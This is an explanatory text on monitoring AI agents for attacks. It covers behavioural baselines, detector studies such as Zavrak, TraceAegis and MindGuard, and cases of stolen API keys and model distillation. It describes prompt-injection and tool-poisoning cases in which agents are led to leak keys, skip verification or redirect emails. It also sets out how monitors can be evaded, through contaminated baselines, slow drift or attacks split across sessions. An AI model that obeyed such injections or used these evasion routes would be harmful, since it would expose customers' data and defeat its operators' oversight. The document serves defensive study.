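A score of 6 shows that the day is unusual, but the shop can't read it as a probability of attack. If daily exports followed a bell curve, a score of 6 or more would occur by chance about once in a billion days. They probably don't follow one, because an event such as a news story about a data leak at another shop might lead dozens of customers to request their files on the same morning. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the shop can conclude from the mean and standard deviation only that days with a score of 6 or more make up no more than 1/(1 + 6²), or one in 37.

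The score also depends on the period over which exports are counted. Eighteen exports within ten minutes might be alarming, but if the agent makes no more that day, its daily total is fairly ordinary. The shop could keep separate counts per minute, hour and day, though this would create more chances for a false alarm.

### A score for sequence

A volume score does not reflect the order of calls. To score order, software can count how often each type of call has followed each other type and use the counts to estimate the probability of each transition. Suppose the log contains 10,000 order lookups, and the agent sent an email straight after 7,000 of them and exported a file straight after only 10. The estimated probabilities are 0.7 and 0.001. Exports rarely follow lookups because customers who want their data usually say so in the ticket, and the agent normally exports the file straight after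 reading the ticket.

The surprise of moving from call a to call b, measured in bits, is

S(a → b) = −log₂ P(b | a),

where P(b | a) is the probability that b comes next after a. Sending an email after a lookup has a surprise of about 0.5 bits, and making an export after one has about 10 bits. Each additional bit means that the transition is half as likely.

To score a whole session, the shop must combine these values. Adding them up gives long sessions high scores even when they are ordinary. Averaging avoids this but can obscure a single strange step. If a session has 40 transitions of 0.5 bits and one of 10 bits, the average is only 0.73 bits. The highest value in the session is a better guide when a single call could cause the harm.

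A transition that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. Software usually avoids this by adding one to the count of every possible transition. With six possible next steps and 10,000 recorded lookups, a step that has never followed a lookup scores about 13 bits. With only 20 recorded lookups, the same step scores under 5 bits, because its absence from so few lookups is much weaker evidence that it is rare.

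This method uses only the previous call, so it can't learn that an export is normal when a customer asked for one four calls ago. Models that use longer histories can learn this, but they need many more sessions to train on because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length.

### A score for content

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers also use embeddings on ordinary software logs. According to Ma and colleagues, embeddings make the analysis more robust when an update changes the wording of messages.

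The shop can compute an embedding for each email the agent sends and measure its distance from earlier ones. A common measure for two embeddings u and v is the cosine distance,

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average of the agent's past delivery replies is (0.9, 0.1). A new reply about a late parcel has the embedding (0.8, 0.2), at a distance of about 0.01. An email listing a customer's past payments has the embedding (0.2, 0.9), at a distance of about 0.68.

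Distance mostly reflects the subject and style of a text. A long, otherwise ordinary reply that includes one line from the private notes may stay close to the average. An honest reply about a broken kettle may lie further away because the agent gets few questions about kettles. The shop could compare each email with its nearest past examples instead of the overall average, so that a small group of kettle replies would count as normal.

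### When only the recipient changes

We can now apply the three scores to two versions of ticket 7731. In the first, the hidden text makes the agent look up the order, export 18 files and email a customer's payment history to the forger. The agent has also made its usual 12 exports that day. In the second, the agent sends the normal delivery reply to the forger's address.

| Score | Honest reply | Exports and payment history | Only the recipient changed |
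|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: exports that day | 12, score 0 | 30, score 6 | 12, score 0 |
| Sequence: most surprising call after the lookup | 0.5 bits | 10 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Content: distance of the email's text | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

In the second attack, the agent makes the same number of calls in the same order with the same text, so the volume, sequence and content scores don't change. Including the recipient's address in the embedding would hardly help, because the agent writes to a different customer in almost every session, so an unfamiliar address is normal.

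A more useful feature is whether the recipient matches the address on file. Suppose the shop now allows replies to other addresses, and 4% of honest replies go to one. The forged address then has a surprise of about 4.6 bits, which is noticeable, but those honest replies get the same score. The feature narrows the search but can't distinguish a customer who has changed her address from one whose reply the forger redirected.

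AEBA's worked example is closer to the first attack. An e-commerce agent makes 95% of its payments through one payment service, mostly for amounts around $40, and produces about 8 events a minute. A prompt injection makes it repeatedly send $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service, at 30 events a minute. The payment service, the recipient, the rate and the mix of activity all differ from the baseline, and the combined score triggers an alert that recommends suspending the agent. The case is hypothetical and easy to detect. A single $40 payment to a new recipient through the usual service would differ from the baseline only in its recipient.

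AEBA also leaves much unspecified about how features are combined. Each event gets a weighted score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the weights and must disclose them to whoever receives the alerts. A score of 1 represents the largest departure seen during the baseline period, so if the busiest day in that period had 40 exports, a day with 400 could score no higher on that feature.

### Peer groups and new agents

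Comparing an agent only with its own past can make a change in the business look like a change in the agent. Suppose the shop runs a support agent in each of six countries, and during an international courier strike the agent in France makes three times its usual number of lookups. The strike is the likely explanation if the other five agents show the same increase, but if they don't, somebody should examine the French agent.

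AEBA calls such a set of agents a peer group. An authority trusted by the operator signs the membership list, so that a hijacked agent can't claim to belong to a group with a looser baseline. The comparison fails when the same cause affects every member. If all six agents run the same model and read the same poisoned help page, they may all misbehave in the same way, so that none stands out.

A new agent has no history for comparison, which engineers call the cold-start problem. After five days of exports, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third, even if the daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve. A true value of 3 could easily come out as 2 or 4, and a day with 30 exports would then score 9 or 4.5. Weekly patterns take longer to learn, and the effect of a December sale takes a year. Under AEBA's recommendation, an agent would need 90 days to fill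 its long-term baseline.

Until then, the shop can use a peer group's baseline, or replay old tickets through the new agent with its tools disconnected and build a baseline from the calls it tries to make. Fixed limits such as "no more than three lookups per ticket" need no history, so they work from the first day.

### Updates and drift

Suppose the shop moves the support agent to a newer model, which tends to check an order again before replying. Lookups per ticket rise overnight from 1.4 to 2.6, and the most common transition is now one that the old model rarely made. Every session looks unusual against the old baseline, so a detector that keeps using it could raise alerts all day even though nothing is wrong. Accepting the new behaviour automatically would also be a mistake, because a malicious change to the agent's software could produce a similar jump.

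AEBA uses signed deployment events to separate expected changes in behaviour from suspicious ones. Whoever changes the code, a dependency or the model version has to record the change. A sudden shift in behaviour soon after such a record is probably an effect of the change, while a shift without one is suspicious. This works well for changes the organisation makes itself, but when a provider updates a hosted model, the organisation may have nothing to sign, and the changed name in the response-model field may be the only clue. An attacker could also act shortly after a genuine update, when the organisation expects strange behaviour.

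The update can also force the shop to rebuild its baseline. Keeping the old model's data widens the range of what counts as normal, because it reflects a different model's behaviour, but discarding it brings back the cold start. A reasonable compromise is to keep features that depend on the business, such as tickets per hour, and relearn those that depend on the model, such as lookups per ticket or the wording of emails. A change in logging can also look like drift. If an upgrade switches to OpenTelemetry's newer field names, the old field appears to fall to zero that day.

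### Contaminated training data

A baseline treats whatever is in its training period as normal, including any attack that nobody noticed. Suppose the shop fits its export baseline on 30 days, and an intruder used the agent to export 60 files on one of them. If the other 29 days are unchanged, the mean rises only from 12 to 13.6, but the standard deviation triples to about 9. A later day with 30 exports then scores 1.8 instead of 6, which is low enough to be missed.

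The median (the middle value of the 30 days) would barely change, so baselines built on medians and similar measures resist this kind of contamination better. They still fail once bad days become common enough.

Gradual contamination is harder to handle because baseline updates are meant to follow slow changes. If harmful activity grows slowly enough that no single day stands out, the software will add it to the baseline as if it were ordinary business growth. AEBA guards against this by comparing the 24-hour baseline with the 90-day one and raising an alert when they diverge. Comparing an agent with its peer group also helps, since one agent's slow change won't appear in the others. Operators can also keep activity that triggered an alert out of the training data until somebody has reviewed it, and compare the current baseline with a frozen copy every few months.

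None of this helps if the agent was malicious from the start, or if its behaviour changes slowly enough to move the 90-day baseline too. AEBA acknowledges that it cannot detect behaviour that is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious", and recommends also checking an agent's software and model before deployment. An attacker who knew the baseline could plan around it, so AEBA tells operators to hide detection thresholds from agents and vary them randomly. It also tells them to keep the baselines confidential, partly because they can reveal how the shop's customers behave.

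### Short-lived identities and long histories

Zero trust favours identities that expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless, but a baseline needs an identity that lasts long enough to build up a history. These aims conflict less when only the credential changes and the name stays the same. The support agent's certificate expires about every hour, but each new one carries the name `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent`, so the log can attach years of activity to that name. AEBA likewise requires operators to preserve an agent's long-term baseline when its keys change.

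The conflict becomes real when the agent itself is temporary. The sub-agent that tracks parcels may exist for a minute and make two calls. If the shop gives it a new name for each ticket, as Booth and colleagues consider in NIST's concept paper, it never has any history. One answer is to build the baseline for something that outlives each agent:

| Basis of the baseline | Advantage | What it loses |
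|---|---|---|
| Definition: the same code, instructions, tools and model | Every short-lived copy shares one history | That history whenever any part of the definition changes |
| Role, such as customer support | History survives new versions and new suppliers | Sensitivity, because it mixes agents with different habits |
| Task, such as delivery questions | Normal activity varies less within one kind of task | Enough examples of rare tasks |

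Profiling by role fits the advice of Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ, who says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that defenders should look for operations that don't make sense for an agent's role. Profiling by task requires a person or a program to decide which task each session belongs to. If a classifier decides by reading the ticket, the ticket's text can influence which baseline the shop applies. A forger could make a delivery question look like a data request, and exports would then seem normal.

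If the shop scores only the total across all copies, it can also miss one that misbehaves. Suppose it handles 1,000 independent tickets a day, with a mean of 1.5 lookups per ticket and a standard deviation of 1. Scored on its own, a session with 60 lookups would be 58.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the daily total is about 32, so the same session would raise that total by less than 2 standard deviations. The shop should therefore fit the baseline on all the copies together but score each session separately.

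Scoring sessions separately still loses the connection between them. An attacker who needs 60 records can take one extra record in each of 60 tickets, so each session's score rises by only 1. If the agent kept the same identity across tickets, the shop could at least see that the agent's total had risen. If each ticket gets a new identity, the shop has to link the sessions through something else that outlasts them, such as the customer account or a keyed hash of the recipient. The hash would link all 60 emails if they went to the same address, but not if the attacker used 60 different addresses.

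## How well detectors find attacks in agents' tool-call records

The shop has to decide whether to log the content of its agent's tool calls. Storing content costs money and creates a privacy risk, so logging only metadata would be better if a detector could find attacks in it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested this on recorded sessions. A detector given only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, did somewhat better than guessing. The same design did much better when it also had the text of the calls and responses.

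### The data and the detectors

Zavrak's main dataset comes from RAS-Eval, a benchmark of 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It has 605 harmless sessions, in which eight language models carried out the tasks, and 3,797 attacked ones. An attack can change what the agent sends to a tool, for instance by substituting another file path, or have a compromised tool return a false result, such as the wrong outcome of a safety check. About 82% of the attacks do both.

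ATBench, the other main dataset, has 502 usable harmless sessions and 497 attacked ones. Its attacks include prompt injections, malicious tools and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The sessions draw on more than 2,000 tools, but a typical session contains only two or three tool calls.

Zavrak turned each session into a graph, with a point for each tool call and a line from each call to the next. The software also draws a line between two calls when data seems to have passed between them, which it judges by whether the start of the earlier response, or a longish word near its start, reappears in the later call's arguments. In the shop's session, lines would join `read_ticket` to `look_up_order` and `look_up_order` to `send_email`. If the ticket began with the customer's email address, a third line would join `read_ticket` to `send_email`.

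Each point also carries numbers that describe the call. The metadata version records the tool's name, the length of its response, and a code that shows whether two calls had the same arguments. The content version uses two embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. Zavrak computed each embedding from the first 512 characters, so the detector's input would not include an instruction hidden further down a long document, though it might include the instruction's effect on later calls.

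A graph neural network then combines each point's numbers with those of its neighbours, summarises the whole graph, and estimates whether the session was attacked. Zavrak compared three such networks, including GraphSAGE, with simpler methods. All of them are supervised classifiers, which learn from sessions already labelled as harmless or attacked. Zavrak trained them on 70% of the RAS-Eval tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 20%, so no test task had appeared in training.

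### Content made the difference

The study's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On RAS-Eval, GraphSAGE reached 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content.

Simpler methods, XGBoost and random forests, did better still. Both combine many decision trees, each of which sorts sessions using yes-or-no tests on their numbers. Zavrak gave them only the average and maximum of each embedding value over the session, with no information about the order of the calls or the connections between them.

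| Dataset | Detector, using content | AUROC | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| RAS-Eval | XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| RAS-Eval | Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| ATBench | GraphSAGE | 0.762 | 64.3% | 26.4% |
| ATBench | Random forest | 0.784 | 61.3% | 21.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flagged. The test tasks contain only about 120 harmless sessions, so a rate of 7.1% means roughly nine false alarms. At the same rate, an organisation with thousands of harmless sessions a day would see far more.

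Logistic regression, which uses only a weighted sum of the numbers, matched GraphSAGE's 0.917 on RAS-Eval. The graph added little there because RAS-Eval's attackers mostly alter the text of calls and responses without changing which tools are called. An attack that made the support agent export 18 files would change the pattern of calls, so these results don't show whether a graph would help detect it.

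Every detector did worse on ATBench. Zavrak attributes this to ATBench's short sessions, which give a detector less text to analyse, and its subtler attacks. The random forest had the best AUROC on ATBench, at 0.784, but it missed almost two in five attacks and flagged a fifth of the harmless sessions.

This is a reason for the shop to capture content. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the shop would have even less data than Zavrak's metadata detector had. It could limit the loss of privacy by computing embeddings at the gateway and deleting the text after scoring the session, but an investigator would then have no text to examine.

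### When a detector learns the task instead of the attack

Researchers commonly test a detector on a random sample of their sessions, held back from training. With agents, this can make a poor detector look good. RAS-Eval has about 47 attacked sessions for each task, so nearly every task appears in both the training and the test data. Since different tasks use different tools, a detector can identify a task by its tools and repeat the label that sessions of that task had in training.

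Suppose the shop tested a detector on old records in which most refund tickets were attacked and most delivery questions were harmless. A detector that flagged every session containing a refund would score well, even on sessions it had never seen. But it would be useless for detecting attacks in a new kind of ticket, and in daily use it would flag every honest refund.

Zavrak measured this effect, known as task leakage, with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring point.

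| Features | Shuffled sessions | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With metadata, most of the apparent skill came from recognising tasks. The content detector also lost some of its score on unseen tasks but remained useful. (The paper gives 0.640 for GraphSAGE with metadata as well, so it may have attached the figure to the wrong network in one place. The figure is also an average of three runs that differed by about 0.1.)

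A mixed dataset can leak information in a similar way. Zavrak combined sessons from both benchmarks with harmless sessions from a third source, and XGBoost's AUROC rose to 0.986. The third source contributed no attacks, so a detector could learn to treat any session in that source's style as harmless. Zavrak therefore does not take the higher score as evidence that pooling data improves detection.

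RAS-Eval may have the same weakness. All its attacked sessions come from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while its harmless sessions come from eight. Zavrak found that metadata could not reveal which harmless sessions came from GLM-4-Flash. But the strong results depend on content, and the check did not test whether a detector could recognise the model's writing style. RAS-Eval has too few harmless GLM-4-Flash sessions to test this, so the 0.975 result may come partly from recognising the model rather than the attack.

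A shop considering a commercial detector should ask how the vendor divided its data between training and testing. It could also run its own test, for example by training the detector on tickets about deliveries and refunds and testing it on tickets about broken kettles.

### Why a changed input is hard to detect

Zavrak broke down GraphSAGE's results from one run by the kind of attack. GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of the 527 attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, 81.8% of the 77 that changed only the output, and 36.8% (21) of the 57 that changed only the input. With so few input-only attacks, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the attacks share a small number of tasks.

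Zavrak's explanation is that replacing a single value barely changes the embedding. Two file paths in the same folder may differ by one word, and an embedding model that represents general meaning will place them close together. The tool then responds correctly to the wrong request, so the response looks ordinary too. Averaging over the session makes the change even smaller.

Zavrak's detectors receive the tool names, arguments and responses but not the user's request, which they would also need. If a user asks for the March report and the agent opens the April one, the record looks the same as if the user had wanted April's. A better embedding model might detect smaller changes, but it would not supply the missing request.

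The version of ticket 7731 that only redirects the reply is an attack of this kind. It changes one argument of `send_email`, and the mail server correctly confirms that it sent the message. The missing fact is the address on file, which comes from outside the session.

### Labelled attacks and finished sessions

Zavrak's classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled attacks and tested on attacks that used the same methods. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers would detect new kinds of attack. The evaluation also didn't cover behavioural analytics, which needs no labelled attacks.

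In one experiment, Zavrak first trained a graph attention network on harmless sessions, without labels, to match two altered copies of the same graph. Zavrak then trained it on labelled sessions and compared it with a network that had skipped the first stage. If training on harmless sessions helped, the first network should have needed fewer labels.

| Share of labels used | With study of harmless sessions | Without it |
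|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.556 | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 100% | 0.939 | 0.944 |

The extra stage did not help on RAS-Eval at any of these levels. This is evidence against one way of learning from normal sessions, but Zavrak did not test another, which scores sessions by their distance from a baseline. The results in the right-hand column are also discouraging for organisations with few recorded attacks, because even 10% of the labels represents hundreds of labelled attacks.

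All of these detectors also analyse a session only after it ends, when the support agent has already sent its email. The shop can still respond to a late alert by revoking the agent's access or warning a customer, but it can't stop the call that caused the harm. Zavrak suggests live scoring of partial sessions as an extension, which would need a rule for how much evidence is enough to act on.

### TraceAegis learns from normal runs

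Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It learns the structure of an agent's work from normal runs, using tool calls and responses that a gateway can record. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. Suppose a patient reports ankle pain and psychological distress:

1. The agent looks up the symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments fit, and then requests checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry.
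2. Past runs contain the two departments in either order. TraceAegis infers that their order doesn't matter and puts both on the same level, below the triage tool.
3. It splits the run into two units, one that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry.
4. A language model turns each unit into a rule and merges similar rules. For example, knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics.
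5. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis checks whether it has seen each unit before. If it has, a language model checks whether the conditions also fit, so a patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to an ear, nose and throat clinic would trigger an alert.

The second step makes TraceAegis much more accurate by keeping it from treating every harmless reordering as an anomaly. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged items that are real attacks or anomalies) and R is recall (the share of real attacks or anomalies that the detector flags). Using the model DeepSeek-V3 in the hospital scenario, TraceAegis scored 0.965 with the levels and 0.756 without them.

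The test data had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, a hospital agent and one that submits purchase requests. The best F1 for the purchasing agent was 0.936. DeepSeek-V3 judging the runs without learned rules scored 0.850 for the hospital agent and 0.842 for the purchasing agent. The published precision and accuracy for TraceAegis with the same model imply about 10 false alarms per 300 normal runs for the hospital agent and 21 for the purchasing agent.

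In the purchasing scenario, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, whichever language model it used. It was less reliable when the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong, such as when the agent sent a service request to the equipment division. It caught 130 of the 150 such runs with the two best models, but only 64 with the smaller Gemma 3.

These tests favoured TraceAegis in two ways. Liu and colleagues created abnormal runs by breaking either the usual order of calls or the link between condition and action, which are the two things TraceAegis checks. Both agents also follow fixed workflows, whereas a general office assistant would often make a harmless sequence of calls for the first time, and TraceAegis would flag it.

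The content check is also deliberately lenient. Two sets of conditions match if they share at least one similar item, and extra items don't count against them. In the shop, an email about the right order could pass this check even if the recipient had changed.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test at a technology company, where an internal team attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent normally collects context, prepares it, analyses code, verifies its findings and writes a report. The team hid instructions in a configuration file in a public repository. When the agent read the file, it changed its own settings and wrote the report before verifying anything. In another attack, the team replaced an ordinary web link with a script that opened an outside connection.

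TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences, or 94.3%. The company was using the agent in practice, but the team planted the attacks in a controlled environment. The paper gives no false positive rate for the company's ordinary traffic. Zavrak's two benchmarks are even less like production use, and Zavrak plans to test on real attack logs as they become available.

### Language models trained as detectors

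A language model can also read the whole record and judge whether it contains an attack. Training a model to do this can work, but the results depend heavily on what the training data contains.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on more than 60,000 agent runs. Half of the runs were sound. The researchers made the other half by inserting an error into a sound run and having a stronger model continue from there. The errors included faulty reasoning, pointless repetition, and continuing after the task was finished or had become impossible. Because the researchers chose where each error went, they could also train the model to identify the first bad step, so that an agent could return to that point and try again.

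Training raised the model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for normal and abnormal runs, from 70.4% to 81.8%. The trained model correctly located and described the error in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. Liu and colleagues also trained the model without any tasks in which the agent acts in a simulated physical environment, then tested it only on those tasks. Macro-F1 was 83.1%, about the same as when training had included such tasks, so TrajAD was not just recognising tasks it had seen in training.

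However, TrajAD's data contains agents' mistakes but no attacks. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions efficiently, without repeating itself or failing, makes none of the errors TrajAD was trained to find. TrajAD also uses the reasoning the agent writes before each call, which a gateway in front of the tools would not receive.

Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a model on attacks, using about 81,000 examples that included synthetic OpenTelemetry traces. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice security questions rose from 43% to 74%. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces, half of them malicious, and asked it to classify each as benign, suspicious or malicious.

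| Actual trace | Model said malicious | Model said suspicious | Model said benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The model labelled 66.7% of the benign traces malicious and correctly labelled 60% of the malicious ones. It treated generating and emailing a report as data theft, and checking disk space as an attempt to exhaust resources. But when an agent read a password file and sent it to an attacker's address, the model called this only suspicious.

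Del Rosario estimates that 90% of the training data concerned attacks and concludes that the model had learned to associate any series of actions with danger. A new prompt told the model that most business workflows are harmless and gave the report workflow as an example, but the overall results did not change. The model's good exam results did not predict its performance on traces. With only 15 benign traces, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%, but even 38% would be far too high for automatic blocking.

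### MindGuard looks inside the model

In an attack known as tool poisoning, an attacker who supplies one of the agent's tools hides instructions in the tool's description. With MCP, the agent's program typically gives the model the descriptions of all available tools at the start, so the hidden text can influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool. For example, a description might say that the agent must read a file of secret keys before it creates a folder. When a user asks for a folder, the agent calls the trusted `read_file` tool to open the keys. The tool-call record shows that call but not the description that prompted it.

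Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, look for the cause inside the model. As a language model writes each word, attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. MindGuard adds up the squares of these weights to estimate how strongly each tool description, and the user's request, influenced a call. For every tool s that the agent did not call, it computes

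α = w(s) / (w(u) + w(c)),

where w(s) is the influence of that tool's description, w(u) that of the user's request, and w(c) that of the description of the tool the agent called. Suppose the poisoned description has an influence of 0.6, the user's request 0.1, and the description of `read_file` 0.3. Then α is 1.5, which is above a threshold of 0.9, so MindGuard blocks the call. In a normal call the unused tool might have an influence of 0.02 and the other two a total of 0.9, which gives an α of about 0.02.

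MindGuard needs no training on labelled attacks, although labels help an operator choose the threshold for flagging a call. It scores each call in less than a second, before the call runs, so it can block an attack as it happens. Wang and colleagues tested it on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tools, and on harmless calls from another dataset. With Qwen3-8B as the agent's model and a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 91.2% of the poisoned calls and none of the 479 harmless ones.

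The main result is an average precision of 94–99% across seven set-ups. Average precision summarises a detector's precision as the operator lowers the threshold to catch more attacks. The range falls to 82–98% when the harmless calls come from sessions that also contain a poisoned description which the model ignored. This test is harder because the detector has to detect whether the malicious text had any effect.

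MindGuard requires access to the model's internal workings. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has this access, while one that uses a model through an API normally depends on the provider for it. Wang and colleagues concede that attention is not a strict record of cause and effect. They argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without drawing the model's attention, but offer no proof.

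The method would not settle the question in ticket 7731 either. Its formula covers the descriptions of unused tools, but the forged notice reaches the model in a tool result. An extended version could trace the new address to the ticket. Like information-flow labels, though, it could not show who supplied the address.

### The results side by side

| Detector | Data | Labels used in training | Metric | Result |
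|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak: XGBoost on content | RAS-Eval: 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions | Harmless and attacked | AUROC | 0.975 |
| Zavrak: random forest on content | ATBench: 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions | Harmless and attacked | AUROC | 0.784 |
| Liu and colleagues: TraceAegis | Two agents, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs | Normal runs only | Best F1 | 0.965 and 0.936 |
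| Liu and colleagues: TrajAD | 63,484 runs, half with inserted errors | Sound runs and errors, no attacks | Macro-F1 | 0.818 |
| Wang and colleagues: MindGuard | MCPTox and harmless calls, seven set-ups | None | Average precision | 0.94 to 0.99; 0.82 to 0.98 in the harder test |
| Del Rosario: 8-billion-parameter language model | 30 traces, half malicious | Mostly attack examples | False positive rate | 0.667 |

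The detectors can't be ranked by the last column, because its metrics respond differently to the mix of attacks and harmless activity. On RAS-Eval, 86% of the sessions are attacked, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.93 but an AUROC of only 0.5. Average precision also depends on the mix. In MindGuard's harder test, random guessing would score about 0.77 for the model Phi-4, because it followed so many of the poisoned descriptions, and about 0.08 for Qwen3-8B, which followed few.

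### Which attacks leave evidence in the record

Attacks that change which tools an agent uses, or in what order, are the easiest to find in a tool-call record. If the agent's normal work is regular, a detector can find them without reading the content of the calls. Examples are the agent that wrote its report before verifying its findings and a support agent that suddenly exports 18 files. A new pattern of calls is weaker evidence of an attack when the agent's tasks vary widely, because many of its harmless sessions also contain new patterns.

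False tool responses usually leave evidence in the text of tool-call records, especially when the agent's inputs change as well. Detectors need that text to find them and have been most successful on attacks that resemble their training examples.

When an attacker replaces one plausible value with another, the record includes the harmful call but may have nothing to show that it is wrong. The shop needs to compare the call with a separate fact, such as the user's original request or the address on file. Detecting tool poisoning also requires a comparison like this. If the shop also logs tool descriptions and users' requests, an investigator can see that the user asked for a folder and the agent opened a file of keys. Even then, only the model's internal workings could indicate which description influenced the call.

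Some attacks involve no tool calls, so they don't appear in the tool-call record. For example, hidden text might lead the agent to give a customer false advice in a chat window. Zavrak had to leave sessions without tool calls out of both datasets because this kind of detector has nothing to score in them.

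## Stolen keys, model copying and coordinated misuse in account traffic

A company that sells access to a language model sees the model calls of all its customers, but not their other systems, such as mail servers and order databases. It usually learns a baseline of normal use for each account or API key, since these persist across many sessions. At this level, it can look for thieves using a customer's key, competitors copying the model through mass querying, and attackers who split a harmful project into ordinary-looking requests.

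### A stolen key

Suppose the shop normally uses its API key from two servers in one country, calls a single model and spends about $80 a day. A thief finds the key in a copy of the shop's phone app. His calls come from an unfamiliar network. He first sends short test requests to find out which models the key can access, and then the spending jumps.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Fact that would help |
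|---|---|---|
| Calls from a new location | The shop has moved its servers | The shop's deployment records |
| Sudden spending | A sale, or a fault that makes the agent repeat calls | The number of tickets that day |
| Short calls to many models | A developer is comparing models before an upgrade | Whether anyone planned a comparison |

All three signals within an hour would be harder to explain than any one alone. But the provider may have to ask the shop for the facts in the last column, since they are in the shop's records.

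The shop has the opposite problem, because the thief's calls go straight to the provider and the shop's gateway never records them. The calls do appear on the provider's bill, which the shop may already compare with its log to find staff who bypass the gateway. If daily use has a standard deviation of 1.5 million tokens, a thief who uses a million adds only 0.67 to a volume score. A gap of a million tokens between the bill and the log is much clearer evidence that somebody else is using the key, although a member of staff who bypassed the gateway could also have caused it.

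Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several such thefts. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords. Another group hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system gave the group the vendor's keys to several model providers. The group then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

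Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain and probe an identity company. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic disrupted both operations and, in the ShinyHunters case, banned accounts and contacted victims.

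These outcomes are weak evidence for the three signals, because Anthropic does not say what first exposed the use of the keys. It does explain that such use is hard to find because the provider's records attribute the thief's calls to the key's owner, whose own calls continue alongside them. A single baseline for the whole key could miss a thief who makes few calls. Grouping the key's calls by location and type of work would be better, so that the shop's delivery replies don't hide somebody else's scans of political websites.

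Late detection can be expensive. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials and victims who faced hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud charges. A hard spending cap would limit the loss even if nobody recognised the theft, though it could also cut off the shop's own agent on a busy day. A thief who had copied only a proof-of-possession token would be unable to use it.

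### PRADA and the copying of image classifiers

In model extraction, someone sends a model many queries and uses the responses to train another model. Companies legitimately use this training technique, called distillation, on their own models, but a competitor who does it without permission breaks the provider's terms.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *PRADA*, built an early detector of extraction attacks on models that sort images into classes. Attackers at the time often had few real images, so they made more by altering each one in small, calculated steps. PRADA looks for the pattern this leaves in one client's queries:

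1. The model assigns the new image xᵢ to a class cᵢ, such as "stop sign".
2. PRADA measures the distance from xᵢ to the nearest earlier query in the same class, dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, taken over every earlier query j with cⱼ = cᵢ.
3. It collects these distances, removes extreme values, and uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to measure how closely the rest follow a bell curve.
4. It raises an alert if the fit falls below a threshold.

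PRADA detects model extraction by examining the distances between the images a client sends. The researchers found that these distances roughly follow a bell curve for honest clients, who send varied images. An attacker's calculated alterations add a cluster of nearly equal distances, which distorts the curve even if no single image looks suspicious. In tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, PRADA detected every extraction attack then in the research literature and raised no false alarms.

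The method is harder to apply to text. Two images of the same size can be compared pixel by pixel, but comparing two prompts requires an embedding, and the distance then depends mostly on subject and style. A chat model also has no short list of classes to sort the queries into.

The larger problem is that the distances between honest text prompts need not follow a bell curve. The shop's agent sends the same instructions with every call, so its prompts lie close together, with a jump whenever a ticket concerns something unusual. PRADA applied unchanged might flag the shop every day. Someone copying a language model can ask ordinary questions, with no calculated alterations to detect, and can divide them among thousands of accounts, whereas PRADA examined each client separately.

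### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures for the individual laboratories add up to about 16.6 million, consistent with that total. In September, Anthropic reported further activity by seven laboratories, including the original three.

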